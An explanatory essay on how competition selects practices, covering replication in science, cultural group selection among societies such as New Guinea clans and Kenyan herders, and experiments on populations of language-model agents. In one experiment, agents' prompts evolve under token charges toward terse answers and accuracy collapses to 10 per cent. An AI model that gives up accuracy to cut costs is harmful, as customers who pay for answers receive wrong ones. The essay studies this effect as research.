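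To find out why, they compared equal numbers of careful and careless laboratories in a simpler model without evolution. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless laboratories escaped detection and had the highest scores. In the full model, new laboratories copy the top performer in a sample, so the average matters less than the few careless laboratories that escape detection.

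Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed most of the results. They also found a coding error in the original program, where a laboratory's tendency to replicate could evolve but had no effect on what the laboratory studied. In the corrected version, replications rose to almost 100 per cent of studies, because journals always published them and laboratories could do them carelessly. When effort had fallen far enough, careless new research became more advantageous than replication, and replication declined. The original conclusion still held, but replication was at first part of the decline in effort instead of slowing it.

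The decline can be avoided in some models. In *The natural selection of good science* (2021), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin modelled laboratories that could spend effort on theory, which helped them choose hypotheses more likely to be true. Theory could restore careful methods even without replication.

### Has it happened in real science?

Smaldino and McElreath's main evidence concerns statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned of low power in psychology in 1962, and others repeated the warning for decades. Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 reviews of papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so studies would miss such effects about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of increasing over that period.

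This suggests that advice alone did little, as one would expect if careers depended on something else. Competition for jobs was intense. Smaldino and McElreath report that evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. But the model predicts that methods get worse, whereas statistical power stayed low throughout rather than falling. Small studies also cost less money, so they might have persisted even if no one copied successful laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

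Psychology has since improved. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time* reports that the median sample in six journals grew from 40 in 1995 to 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 articles for results that only just reach statistical significance, which tend to replicate less often. These fell from 32 per cent of all significant results before 2012 to nearly 26 per cent in 2024, about the share expected from studies with 80 per cent power.

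Incentives have partly changed too. Bogdan explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that leading journals used to publish weaker results than other journals but now publish stronger ones. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report weaker results, but he attributes about two-thirds of this difference to their choice of expensive and difficult topics. These findings count against the idea that competition must keep making methods worse, but they are compatible with methods following rewards. The change was also fast enough to suggest that many established researchers deliberately changed their methods, a process the model leaves out.

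Direct tests of published findings are less encouraging. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Success did not vary significantly with year of publication, though the project could not capture improvements after 2018. A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, because the two studies may differ in ways that affect the result.

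The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) instead ask whether studies get the direction of an effect right. By that standard, a study that exaggerates a real effect may still be informative. In *The Power of Science*, Wang, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) link low power to failed replications and suggest that the problem is worse in some disciplines than in others.

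### Paying for plans instead of results

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

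Registered reports remove the reward for positive results, but not the reward for working quickly. If journals in Smaldino and McElreath's model published every result, a laboratory with an effort of 1 would still publish 1.6 times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, down from almost nine times as many. Real registered reports may reduce this advantage further, because reviewers can reject a careless plan.

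A study by Christopher Allen and David Mehler, cited in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), found far more negative results in registered reports than in other papers. The evidence is more mixed for ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan publicly but no journal promises to publish the study. In parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, *Study preregistration* (2026) found that results supported 16 per cent of hypotheses in preregistered studies and 46.6 per cent in others. But *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower proportion of positive results in the preregistered ones, although they more often included calculations of statistical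 power.

Researchers also depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a review of brain-recording research in which only 15 of 92 published papers had fully followed their registered plans. Some of these plans were registered reports. Most comparisons cannot show that a reform caused the difference, because careful researchers may be more likely to adopt it. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies of such reforms, of which only five were randomised experiments.

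Time is another obstacle. According to *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency*, registered reports reduce selective reporting, but researchers find them time-consuming. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* counts only 62 registered reports in *PLOS One* since the journal introduced the format in 2020. A laboratory that takes longer over each paper publishes fewer, which puts it at a disadvantage wherever hiring committees count papers.

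Funding agencies could counter this disadvantage. Smaldino and colleagues extended the model so that laboratories needed grants to do research, while careers still depended on the number of papers. A lottery that excluded laboratories with high false positive rates greatly reduced false findings, especially if journals also published negative results and reviewers caught more errors. Without funding that favoured careful methods, changes to journals and peer review still made the published literature more reliable but were less likely to improve laboratories' methods. The lottery depends on funders being able to recognise careful work, which is much harder to do from a real grant application than in a model.

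## Whether competition between societies selects good institutions

People designed some rules, such as the terms of registered reports, to redirect competition. Many customs about property, marriage and trade have no known designer, yet they often seem to benefit the societies that keep them. One explanation is that societies compete much as firms do, and those with better rules displace the rest.

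### Hayek's argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek developed this explanation from the 1960s onwards, most fully in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He distinguished the rules that individuals follow from the order that results when many people follow them. A trader may keep promises out of habit or fear of the gods. If a whole community keeps its promises, its members can lend money, deal with strangers and specialise. Hayek argued that such communities could feed more people, so they grew, and outsiders joined or copied them. Property and contract spread in this way even though nobody had planned them or understood their effects. He concluded that reformers should hesitate to discard a tradition just because they cannot see its purpose.

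In a 1967 essay, Hayek cited Wynne-Edwards's book on animals that supposedly limit their own breeding, and Hayek's argument has a gap similar to the book's. The economist Viktor Vanberg objected in 1986 that Hayek had not explained why individuals would keep following rules that benefit the group. A trader who cheats in secret, for example, profits from cheating and still enjoys the benefits of an honest community.

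### Why culture might succeed where genes fail

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have tried to fill this gap with the theory of cultural group selection. In this theory, norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outcompete or absorb other groups, or because other groups copy them.

Competition between societies can select institutions only if the societies differ, and migration tends to make them alike. Suppose everyone in one village keeps a rule and nobody in the next village does, and in each generation a tenth of each village moves to the other. If each child copies one adult at random, the difference between the villages shrinks by a fifth per generation. After ten generations, 55 per cent of people keep the rule in one village and 45 per cent in the other. If each child instead observes three adults and does what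 most of them do, the children of migrants usually adopt the local custom, and the villages settle at about 94 and 6 per cent.

With random copying, the share of the variation between groups, *F*, is only about 0.012 after ten generations. A costly rule can spread only if *bF* > *c*, so its benefit, *b*, would have to be more than about 87 times its cost, *c*. With conformity, *F* stays at about 0.78, and the benefit has to be only more than about 1.3 times the cost.

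Punishment can also preserve differences between villages. Suppose a villager who skips work on the irrigation canal saves 1 unit of effort but loses 3 if everyone else punishes shirkers, and proportionally less if fewer people do. Villagers do better by working if more than a third of the others punish shirkers. Punishing takes effort too, so some villagers may leave it to others, but it takes very little effort when hardly anyone shirks. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that benefits nobody.

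Two villages can have different norms that are both stable. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) gives the example of two rules about stealing livestock. One forbids stealing from anyone who follows the same rule, and the other protects only relatives. A herder gains nothing by adopting the wider rule while the neighbours follow the narrower one. But a population with the wider rule loses fewer animals to theft among its own members, so it may grow faster, attract migrants or be copied by other groups.

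This makes group selection much easier, because someone who follows an established norm, unlike an altruist, does better than someone in the same group who breaks it. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, argue that competition between groups then only has to select among stable states, and that the usual objections to group selection do not apply. In ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020), the anthropologist Sarah Mathew argues that culture helps humans cooperate by allowing groups to differ and therefore compete, rather than directly, as people often think.

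### How much neighbouring societies differ

*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring populations. For culture, it used answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. The share of variation that lay between neighbours, *F*, was roughly ten times as large for culture as for genes. If *F* were 0.05 for a cultural trait and 0.005 for a genetic one, the benefit would have to be 20 times the cost for the cultural trait to spread and 200 times for the genetic one.

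The comparison shows that selection between groups has more variation to act on in culture than in genes, but not that such selection has occurred. Survey answers may have little to do with whether a society prospers. Differences can also be much smaller within a country, where ethnic groups typically account for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in answers. However, countries do not seem to be losing their differences. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures and found that values diverged worldwide between 1981 and 2022, although they converged within regions.

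Larger differences between groups can help or hinder the spread of a useful trait. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, point out that the condition *bF* > *c* assumes fixed costs and benefits. They also analyse games in which the best choice depends on what others do. In one, a hunter who goes after a stag gets 5 if his partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while a hunter of hares always gets 2. If a tenth of people hunt stags, stag hunting spreads only if *F* is above one third, so larger differences between groups help. They can hinder when people gain by doing different things, like potters who trade with farmers. Potters do best scattered among farmers, so gathering them into villages of their own would slow the spread of pottery.

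### Clan wars in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to estimate how fast groups replace one another. Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Rates among New Guinean peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7.

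A clan typically disappeared when it lost a war and its members went to live with relatives in other clans. These refugees would have carried their genes with them, which weakens genetic selection between clans. But if they adopted their hosts' customs, their old customs disappeared with the clan.

Soltis and colleagues estimated from these rates that a trait that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a population of groups. A simple calculation gives similar figures, assuming that groups with the trait never disappear, groups without it disappear at the observed rate, and surviving groups split at random to replace those lost.

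| Groups without the trait lost per generation | Years for the trait to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of groups |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 |
| 16.7% | 600 |
| 31.3% | 290 |

These assumptions favour fast selection. If the trait only halved a group's risk of disappearing, the 600 years in the middle row would become 1,150. Selection of this kind is too slow to explain customs that change within a few lifetimes, but it could matter over the roughly 10,000 years in which societies have grown from bands and villages into states. Imitation could work faster, because a group can copy a neighbour's rule without first being defeated in war.

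The rates do not show that clans disappeared because of their customs. Turchin adds that the warring clans belonged to the same ethnic and linguistic groups, so he doubts that their wars did much to select among cultures. Whole cultures rarely disappeared, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. He attributes this to mountains and forests, which kept wars small. On open grassland such as the Eurasian steppe, a single people could spread its language over thousands of kilometres.

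### Herders in northern Kenya

If competition between cultural groups has shaped norms, people should feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than to help others. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction by interviewing 759 herders from nine clans of the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who compete for pasture, water and livestock and sometimes kill each other in cattle raids.

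To measure cultural differences, Handley and Mathew asked people whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as raiding, crime and family life. They also described 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and asked whether that person had acted rightly. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, depending on the version a participant heard.

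Between clans within an ethnic group, *F* was at most 0.058. Between ethnic groups it ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so a costly norm could spread if its benefit were at least about 5 to 12 times its cost. The largest genetic value in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo was 0.002, at which the benefit would have to be 500 times the cost.

As predicted, people were less willing to endorse cooperation across larger cultural differences. According to ProSocial World (2020), the rates were well above 0.8 within an ethnic group and between 0.4 and 0.6 across ethnic groups. In Handley and Mathew's statistical model, an increase in *F* from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability that someone would endorse cooperation.

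Groups that live farther apart also differ more in culture, and the correlation of 0.93 makes it hard to separate the effects of distance and culture. Handley and Mathew reply that distance had no significant effect once they included cultural difference. Norms about raiding also predicted cooperation best, even though they were less closely tied to distance, with a correlation of 0.63. But the direction of cause remains uncertain, since peoples who cooperate may become more alike by spending more time together. The study also recorded only once what people said was right, and it did not follow groups as they grew, shrank or copied one another.

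The Rendille are an exception. They were more willing to endorse cooperation with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have deliberated and chosen this norm.

### What a functional explanation has to show

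The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that social scientists often explain an institution by its benefits without showing how those benefits keep it going. He held that for such an explanation to be valid, the institution must have an effect that benefits the group. The people who maintain the institution must not intend the effect, and the group must not recognise where the benefit comes from. The effect must also sustain the institution through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

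Suppose a village bans fishing while the fish spawn, because people believe a spirit is angry in those weeks. The ban keeps fish plentiful, but this alone does not explain why it exists. Perhaps well-fed villages start more new villages, which inherit the belief. Perhaps neighbours adopt the religion of villages that seem prosperous. Or perhaps a priest worked out that a ban would keep fish plentiful and invented the spirit to make people obey, in which case the explanation is foresight.

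Cultural group selection answers Elster's objection in principle, because it specifies how an institution's benefits to a group could cause it to spread. Researchers still have to show that this happened for each institution. Soltis and colleagues measured how often groups disappeared, and Handley and Mathew found norms that fit the theory, but neither study showed that a particular norm spread because of its benefits.

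### Customs that harm the people who keep them

*Sick Societies* (1992), by the anthropologist Robert Edgerton, describes customs that seem to do more harm than good. One was practised by the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, who believed that semen made women fertile. On her wedding night, a bride had sex with many men of her husband's clan. The custom apparently caused infections that made many women infertile, and the Marind-anim kept up their numbers partly by kidnapping children from neighbouring peoples.

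Such cases refute the idea that a custom must be useful because it has lasted. They are weaker evidence against cultural group selection, which allows harmful norms to persist. Conformity and punishment can stabilise a bad norm as well as a good one, and a group with a better norm may take centuries to replace a group with a worse one, if the two live near each other at all. The Marind-anim could expand at their neighbours' expense despite their harmful customs, because they were formidable raiders.

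But this defence makes the theory harder to test. If useful customs are taken as evidence that selection has worked, and harmful ones as evidence that it has not had time to work, almost any custom fits the theory. To avoid this, researchers have to predict which customs should have disappeared, given how often groups in a region replace one another.

Harm can also spread much faster than selection can respond. The Fore of New Guinea ate their dead relatives at funerals, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Kuru became an epidemic in the first half of the twentieth century, and the Fore gave up the practice within a few decades under pressure from colonial authorities. Collins notes in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection* that Boyd and Richerson describe the spread of this practice as group selection, and asks which trait they think spread. It could have been eating the dead, or a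 general tendency to conform to the group's rituals.

The philosopher Carlos Santana and his colleagues raised a related problem in 2016: a group's success may not explain why one of its customs spread and another did not. Less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's customs. For example, converts often combine a new religion with parts of their old one.

### Is it selection?

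Steven Pinker argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that the theory of group selection uses the word "selection" so loosely that the word explains little. In natural selection, replicators make copies of themselves, random errors create variants, and success means leaving more copies. But an empire that conquers its neighbours may grow without leaving any copies. Its laws and weapons come from people trying to solve problems, not from random errors. Pinker thought the word "selection" adds nothing to a historian's account of such events. He also argued that people who die for their group have often been forced or deceived into it.

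Defenders of the theory use a broader definition. Richerson et al. (2003) follow George Price's approach, in which heritable variation between units at any level above the individual is enough for group selection. Henrich describes group selection in genetic models as one of several accounting systems that can often represent the same process; inclusive fitness is another.

Lewontin's three principles support the broader definition, since they do not require variation to be random. Selection can act on deliberate inventions as long as some spread more than others. Pinker's point about copies is stronger. Researchers can count clans that split or villages that adopt a neighbour's rule, and measure how much more often those with a given norm do so. A single growing empire provides no copies to count, so saying that selection favoured it only restates that it grew.

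Even where groups can be counted, selection between them may not be what spreads a norm. Collins describes an example in which groups with puritan norms have fewer drinkers and a higher total payoff. People from other groups then copy the most successful individuals they meet, many of whom are puritans. Boyd and Richerson call this group selection, but Collins points out that the norm also spreads because individuals gain by adopting it.

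### Rules that villagers wrote

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. This solved the problem of Hardin's herders, who each gain by adding another cow. An official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it.

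Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like this one with others that had failed. The particular rules varied greatly, but the successful cases tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
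- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments let users make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones that manage their own affairs.

In 2013 D. S. Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox linked these principles to multilevel selection, because the principles stop members from gaining at one another's expense. But rules can do this without having arisen through competition between groups. The villagers of Törbel could see that too many cows would ruin the pasture and wrote a rule to prevent it, so the rule can be explained without a history of careless villages dying out.

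People without writing can also design institutions. *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection* (Boehm 1996) uses detailed accounts of three tribal societies to show how such people discuss their options in an emergency and decide as a group. Design and selection can also work together, as when people invent several rules and communities then drop those that fail and copy those that work. To tell how much each contributed, a researcher would need to know whether people foresaw a rule's effects and whether communities without it failed or changed their minds.

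### What helps a society expand

People who design institutions can try to improve others' lives, although rulers may design rules mainly for their own benefit. Competition between societies is not directed at that goal. Hayek measured success by population growth and saw no reason to expect that practices which feed more people also make them happier.

Competition between societies may have helped farming spread even though it lowered average welfare. Skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers they replaced, but farming fed many more people on the same land. Suppose a valley can support 100 foragers with a welfare of 10 each or 1,000 farmers with a welfare of 7 each. The farmers will probably win any fight over the land. If they do, average welfare will fall by 30 per cent, but total welfare will rise from 1,000 to 7,000, so whether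 this is an improvement depends on the measure.

War can lower both measures. Suppose some societies spend a third of their harvest on warriors and weapons and conquer the societies that do not. When only armed societies are left, each has a third less to live on and no advantage over its rivals, like trees that have all grown tall. Nothing has suppressed the conflict between these societies, even if selection between them has suppressed conflict inside each one.

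Among Turkana herders in one area of Kenya, cattle raids cause half of all deaths of adult men. Handley and Mathew report that the herders know the danger and that elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples and discourage raids on fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million. Handley and Mathew take this as evidence for cultural group selection, because norms that people chose for their own benefit would presumably forbid all raiding. If they are right, selection between groups has made the Turkana more cooperative with each other but also much more likely to die in a raid.

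Competition through migration or imitation may serve people better than competition through conquest. Conquest favours whatever wins wars, but imitation favours what outsiders admire, and migration favours what migrants want, such as safety or higher wages. A society that treats its members badly may lose them if they are free to leave, but rulers can stop them from leaving. East Germany's government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than two and a half million people had left for the West.

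## Experiments on selection in populations of AI agents

Researchers can run the same starting population of language-model agents many times, change the rule for choosing which agents to copy, and then read the instructions that the surviving agents follow. Historians cannot rerun the clan wars of New Guinea in a similar way to see which customs would have spread under other conditions.

In an early experiment of this kind, from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had 12 agents play a donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver gives up, so the group earns most if everyone is generous. The more successful half of each generation survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. As Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues recount in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became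 more cooperative over ten generations and earned more. Agents built on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that selection might not have caused these changes. The new agents did not copy the survivors exactly. If a model tends to make strategies a little more generous when it rewrites them, cooperation will rise even if survivors are chosen at random.

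### A market that charged for every word

Pilgrim and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment published in October 2026. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) for 25 rounds. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each task.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were also fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

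An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded the prompts, following an instruction that mentioned neither money nor accuracy. A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, two random agents left, and new agents with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

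| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When agents were fined for errors, they needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even. They lost about 215 units per round on average at the start and earned about 70 by the end. The prompts that spread contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". When agents paid for tokens, they lost about 209 units per round at first and about 60 at the end. Their prompts came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

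The agents did not know how they were rewarded, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned these results. Selection among them was still strong. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 agents in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

In the neutral control condition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent without any selection. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording tends to produce more elaborate prompts, which lead to longer and more accurate answers. Rewording may therefore account for as much as half of the improvement in the market with fines. It cannot explain the collapse in accuracy in the other market, because rewording, if anything, raised accuracy.

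### Harm through a trait without a price

The second market did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy fell because it depended on using tokens, which had a price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, and this uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82.

Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. The Price equation shows how selection on one moves the other. Let *a* be an agent's accuracy, *t* the number of tokens it uses and *w* its fitness. Suppose, as a simplification, that fitness falls in a straight line as token use rises, so that *w* = *u* − *vt*, where *u* and *v* are positive constants. The part of the change in average accuracy that is due to selection is then

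Cov(*w*, *a*)/*W* = −*v* Cov(*t*, *a*)/*W*.

Selection lowers accuracy whenever accurate agents tend to use more tokens, even though accuracy is not part of the fitness formula. The Price equation's other term, for differences between parents and offspring, covers the effect of rewording. The neutral condition provides an estimate of that effect.

This harm differs from the harm in the shared-pot game, where everyone would earn more if everyone contributed. In the market with token charges, an agent that wrote less took nothing from the others, and if all the agents had agreed to show their working, they would all have gone bankrupt sooner. Average profit rose as prompts that saved tokens spread, much as the average rate of copying rises among RNA molecules in a test tube. The harm would fall on customers who pay for sums and get wrong answers.

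The two kinds of harm therefore call for different remedies. Grouping contributors together or punishing free-riders can help in a social dilemma, but neither would have made these agents more accurate. Customers might have improved accuracy by checking the answers and refusing to pay for wrong ones, if the penalty had outweighed the savings on tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that put a price on both traits.

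The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that written working improves accuracy. They also switched off the model's extended thinking, a separate stage of reasoning before it answers. The experiment therefore shows how selection affects a useful trait that is closely tied to a drawback, but not how often useful traits have such drawbacks in other tasks.

### Users who copy higher earners

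The agents in this market never interacted, whereas *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. It simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant playing on their behalf. Users differed in which model they used (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and in whether they told it to be Collective or Selfish.

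Before the simulation, each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude and game, first in plain English and then as computer code. The code played the games, which made it possible to simulate large groups without consulting a model for every move. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, contributions to a pot double and all players share the result equally.
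- In the collective-risk game, every player receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes 1 unit each.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows fully if everyone takes a small share. If everyone takes a large share in the first round, nothing is left.

In each generation, users played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one random other user, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

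1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*π*ⱼ − *π*ᵢ))),

where *π*ᵢ is the user's own payoff, *π*ⱼ is the other's and *β* is the strength of selection. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1 and *β* was 1, so users copied an equally successful person half the time, and even the greatest possible difference in payoff raised this only to 73 per cent. Occasionally a user's model or attitude changed at random.

A user who copied another adopted the same model and attitude, but received a new strategy drawn from those the model had written for that attitude. The new strategy might lack what had made the original successful. Selection could therefore favour models and attitudes that did well on average, but it could not preserve one especially good strategy.

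Willis and colleagues measured welfare by the group's total payoff, on a scale from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best. They ran each simulation 100 times, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
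|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games. The score of 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is also poor, because a group scores about that much when nobody contributes. Groups that fall one contributor short of the number needed score lowest, because nearly half of their members give up a unit without any benefit.

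Groups of four did much better than large groups in the public goods and common-pool games. They also had higher welfare in the collective-risk game, but few users remained Collective. Collective strategies in that game tended to contribute even when enough others were already doing so, so a Selfish player grouped with them could keep its unit without endangering the benefit.

### Why small groups did better

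Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why so many users stayed Collective in groups of four. Small groups formed at random sometimes contain only Collective agents. If those groups do much better than the others, the Collective attitude can persist even though Collective agents usually earn less than Selfish ones in the same group.

Chance differences between groups cannot be the whole explanation. With four players, a single round of this public goods game is the same as the shared-pot game with a multiplier of 2, in which players who always contribute lose out no matter how often chance groups them together.

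The agents' strategies, however, responded to what others did. One typical Collective strategy from Claude Haiku 4.5 contributes in the first round and continues if at least half of the others contributed; otherwise it contributes less often. One from GPT-5.4 Mini stops contributing when fewer than half of the group contribute. These strategies resemble the altruists in the game that Schonmann and colleagues analysed, who lose little in uncooperative groups and gain a great deal over many rounds in cooperative ones.

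Conditional strategies of this kind benefit more from small groups. If 40 per cent of users are Collective, a Collective agent in a group of four has a 35 per cent chance that at least two of its three partners are Collective. In a group of 64, the chance that at least two-thirds of its partners are Collective is less than one in 10,000. Large random groups nearly all have a similar mix of agents, so agents that wait for a cooperative majority hardly ever find one once Collective users are a minority.

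Sampling noise is a less likely explanation. With only four games per generation, some users could look successful because they had met generous partners. Willis and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with 16 games, which averages out much of this luck. In groups of four, the Collective share stayed at 40 per cent in the public goods game and fell from 56 to 54 per cent in the common-pool game. This is compatible with group selection, because more games make users' records more reliable without making the groups more alike.

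The Collective shares are also less impressive than they look. Random changes made both attitudes equally likely, so without selection an average of 50 per cent of users would be Collective. A share of 40 per cent in the public goods game therefore means that selection worked against the Collective attitude, but only weakly. Changing the strength of selection makes this clearer:

| Strength of selection, groups of 4 | Public goods: Collective users | Public goods: welfare | Common pool: Collective users | Common pool: welfare |
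|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| *β* = 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| *β* = 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

In the common-pool game, weak selection seems to have favoured Collective users slightly. Strong selection nearly eliminated them, yet welfare rose to its highest level. This was because 87 per cent of users then had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the Selfish attitude, and its Selfish strategies sustained the resource in groups of four. They were more willing to cooperate in the first round than the other models' Selfish strategies, which gave other conditional strategies cooperation to respond to.

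The labels are therefore a poorer guide to welfare than the strategies are. Gemini's advantage also disappeared in large groups. When 64 players shared the common pool, even groups of only Gemini's Collective strategies reached just about half the best possible welfare.

The simulations suggest that welfare was high in small groups mainly because of conditional strategies, and that chance differences between groups helped Collective users persist. A researcher could measure how much those differences contributed by using the Price equation to split the covariance between attitude and payoff into within-group and between-group parts.

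Studies of games between two players fit this explanation, since an agent with one partner can respond to that partner alone. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on various networks. In this game, a pair does best if both agents cooperate, but each agent gains by defecting. The agents' prompts, in English, French or Hindi, mutated and replicated for 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in all three languages and on every network, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

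*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that cooperative tendencies persisted under selection in a population of 12, and noted the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results. It suggested that the size of the population or the rule for copying might explain the difference. The number of players in each game might also explain it. Which agents succeed can also depend on the model that writes their strategies, as *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) found in an earlier simulation of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents.

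### Rivals at the same table

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) examines population size separately from group size. Its game always has six players, who start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. The target is 120 units, or an equal share of 20 per player. If the pool reaches the target, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings.

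Huynh and colleagues had five models choose each move themselves: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most contributed about the same amount regardless of the risk. Gemini almost always gave exactly 2 units per round, and Grok gave far more than its share. Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so all-Qwen groups almost always missed the target.

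Huynh and colleagues had every pair of models play these games together in every possible split and measured their average payoffs. The agents did not copy one another during the games. Huynh and colleagues instead used the payoffs to calculate what would happen in a population whose members copy higher earners, with the same copying rule that Willis and colleagues used. New models entered this population so rarely that one model normally made up all of it, and the calculation gave the share of time each model would do so.

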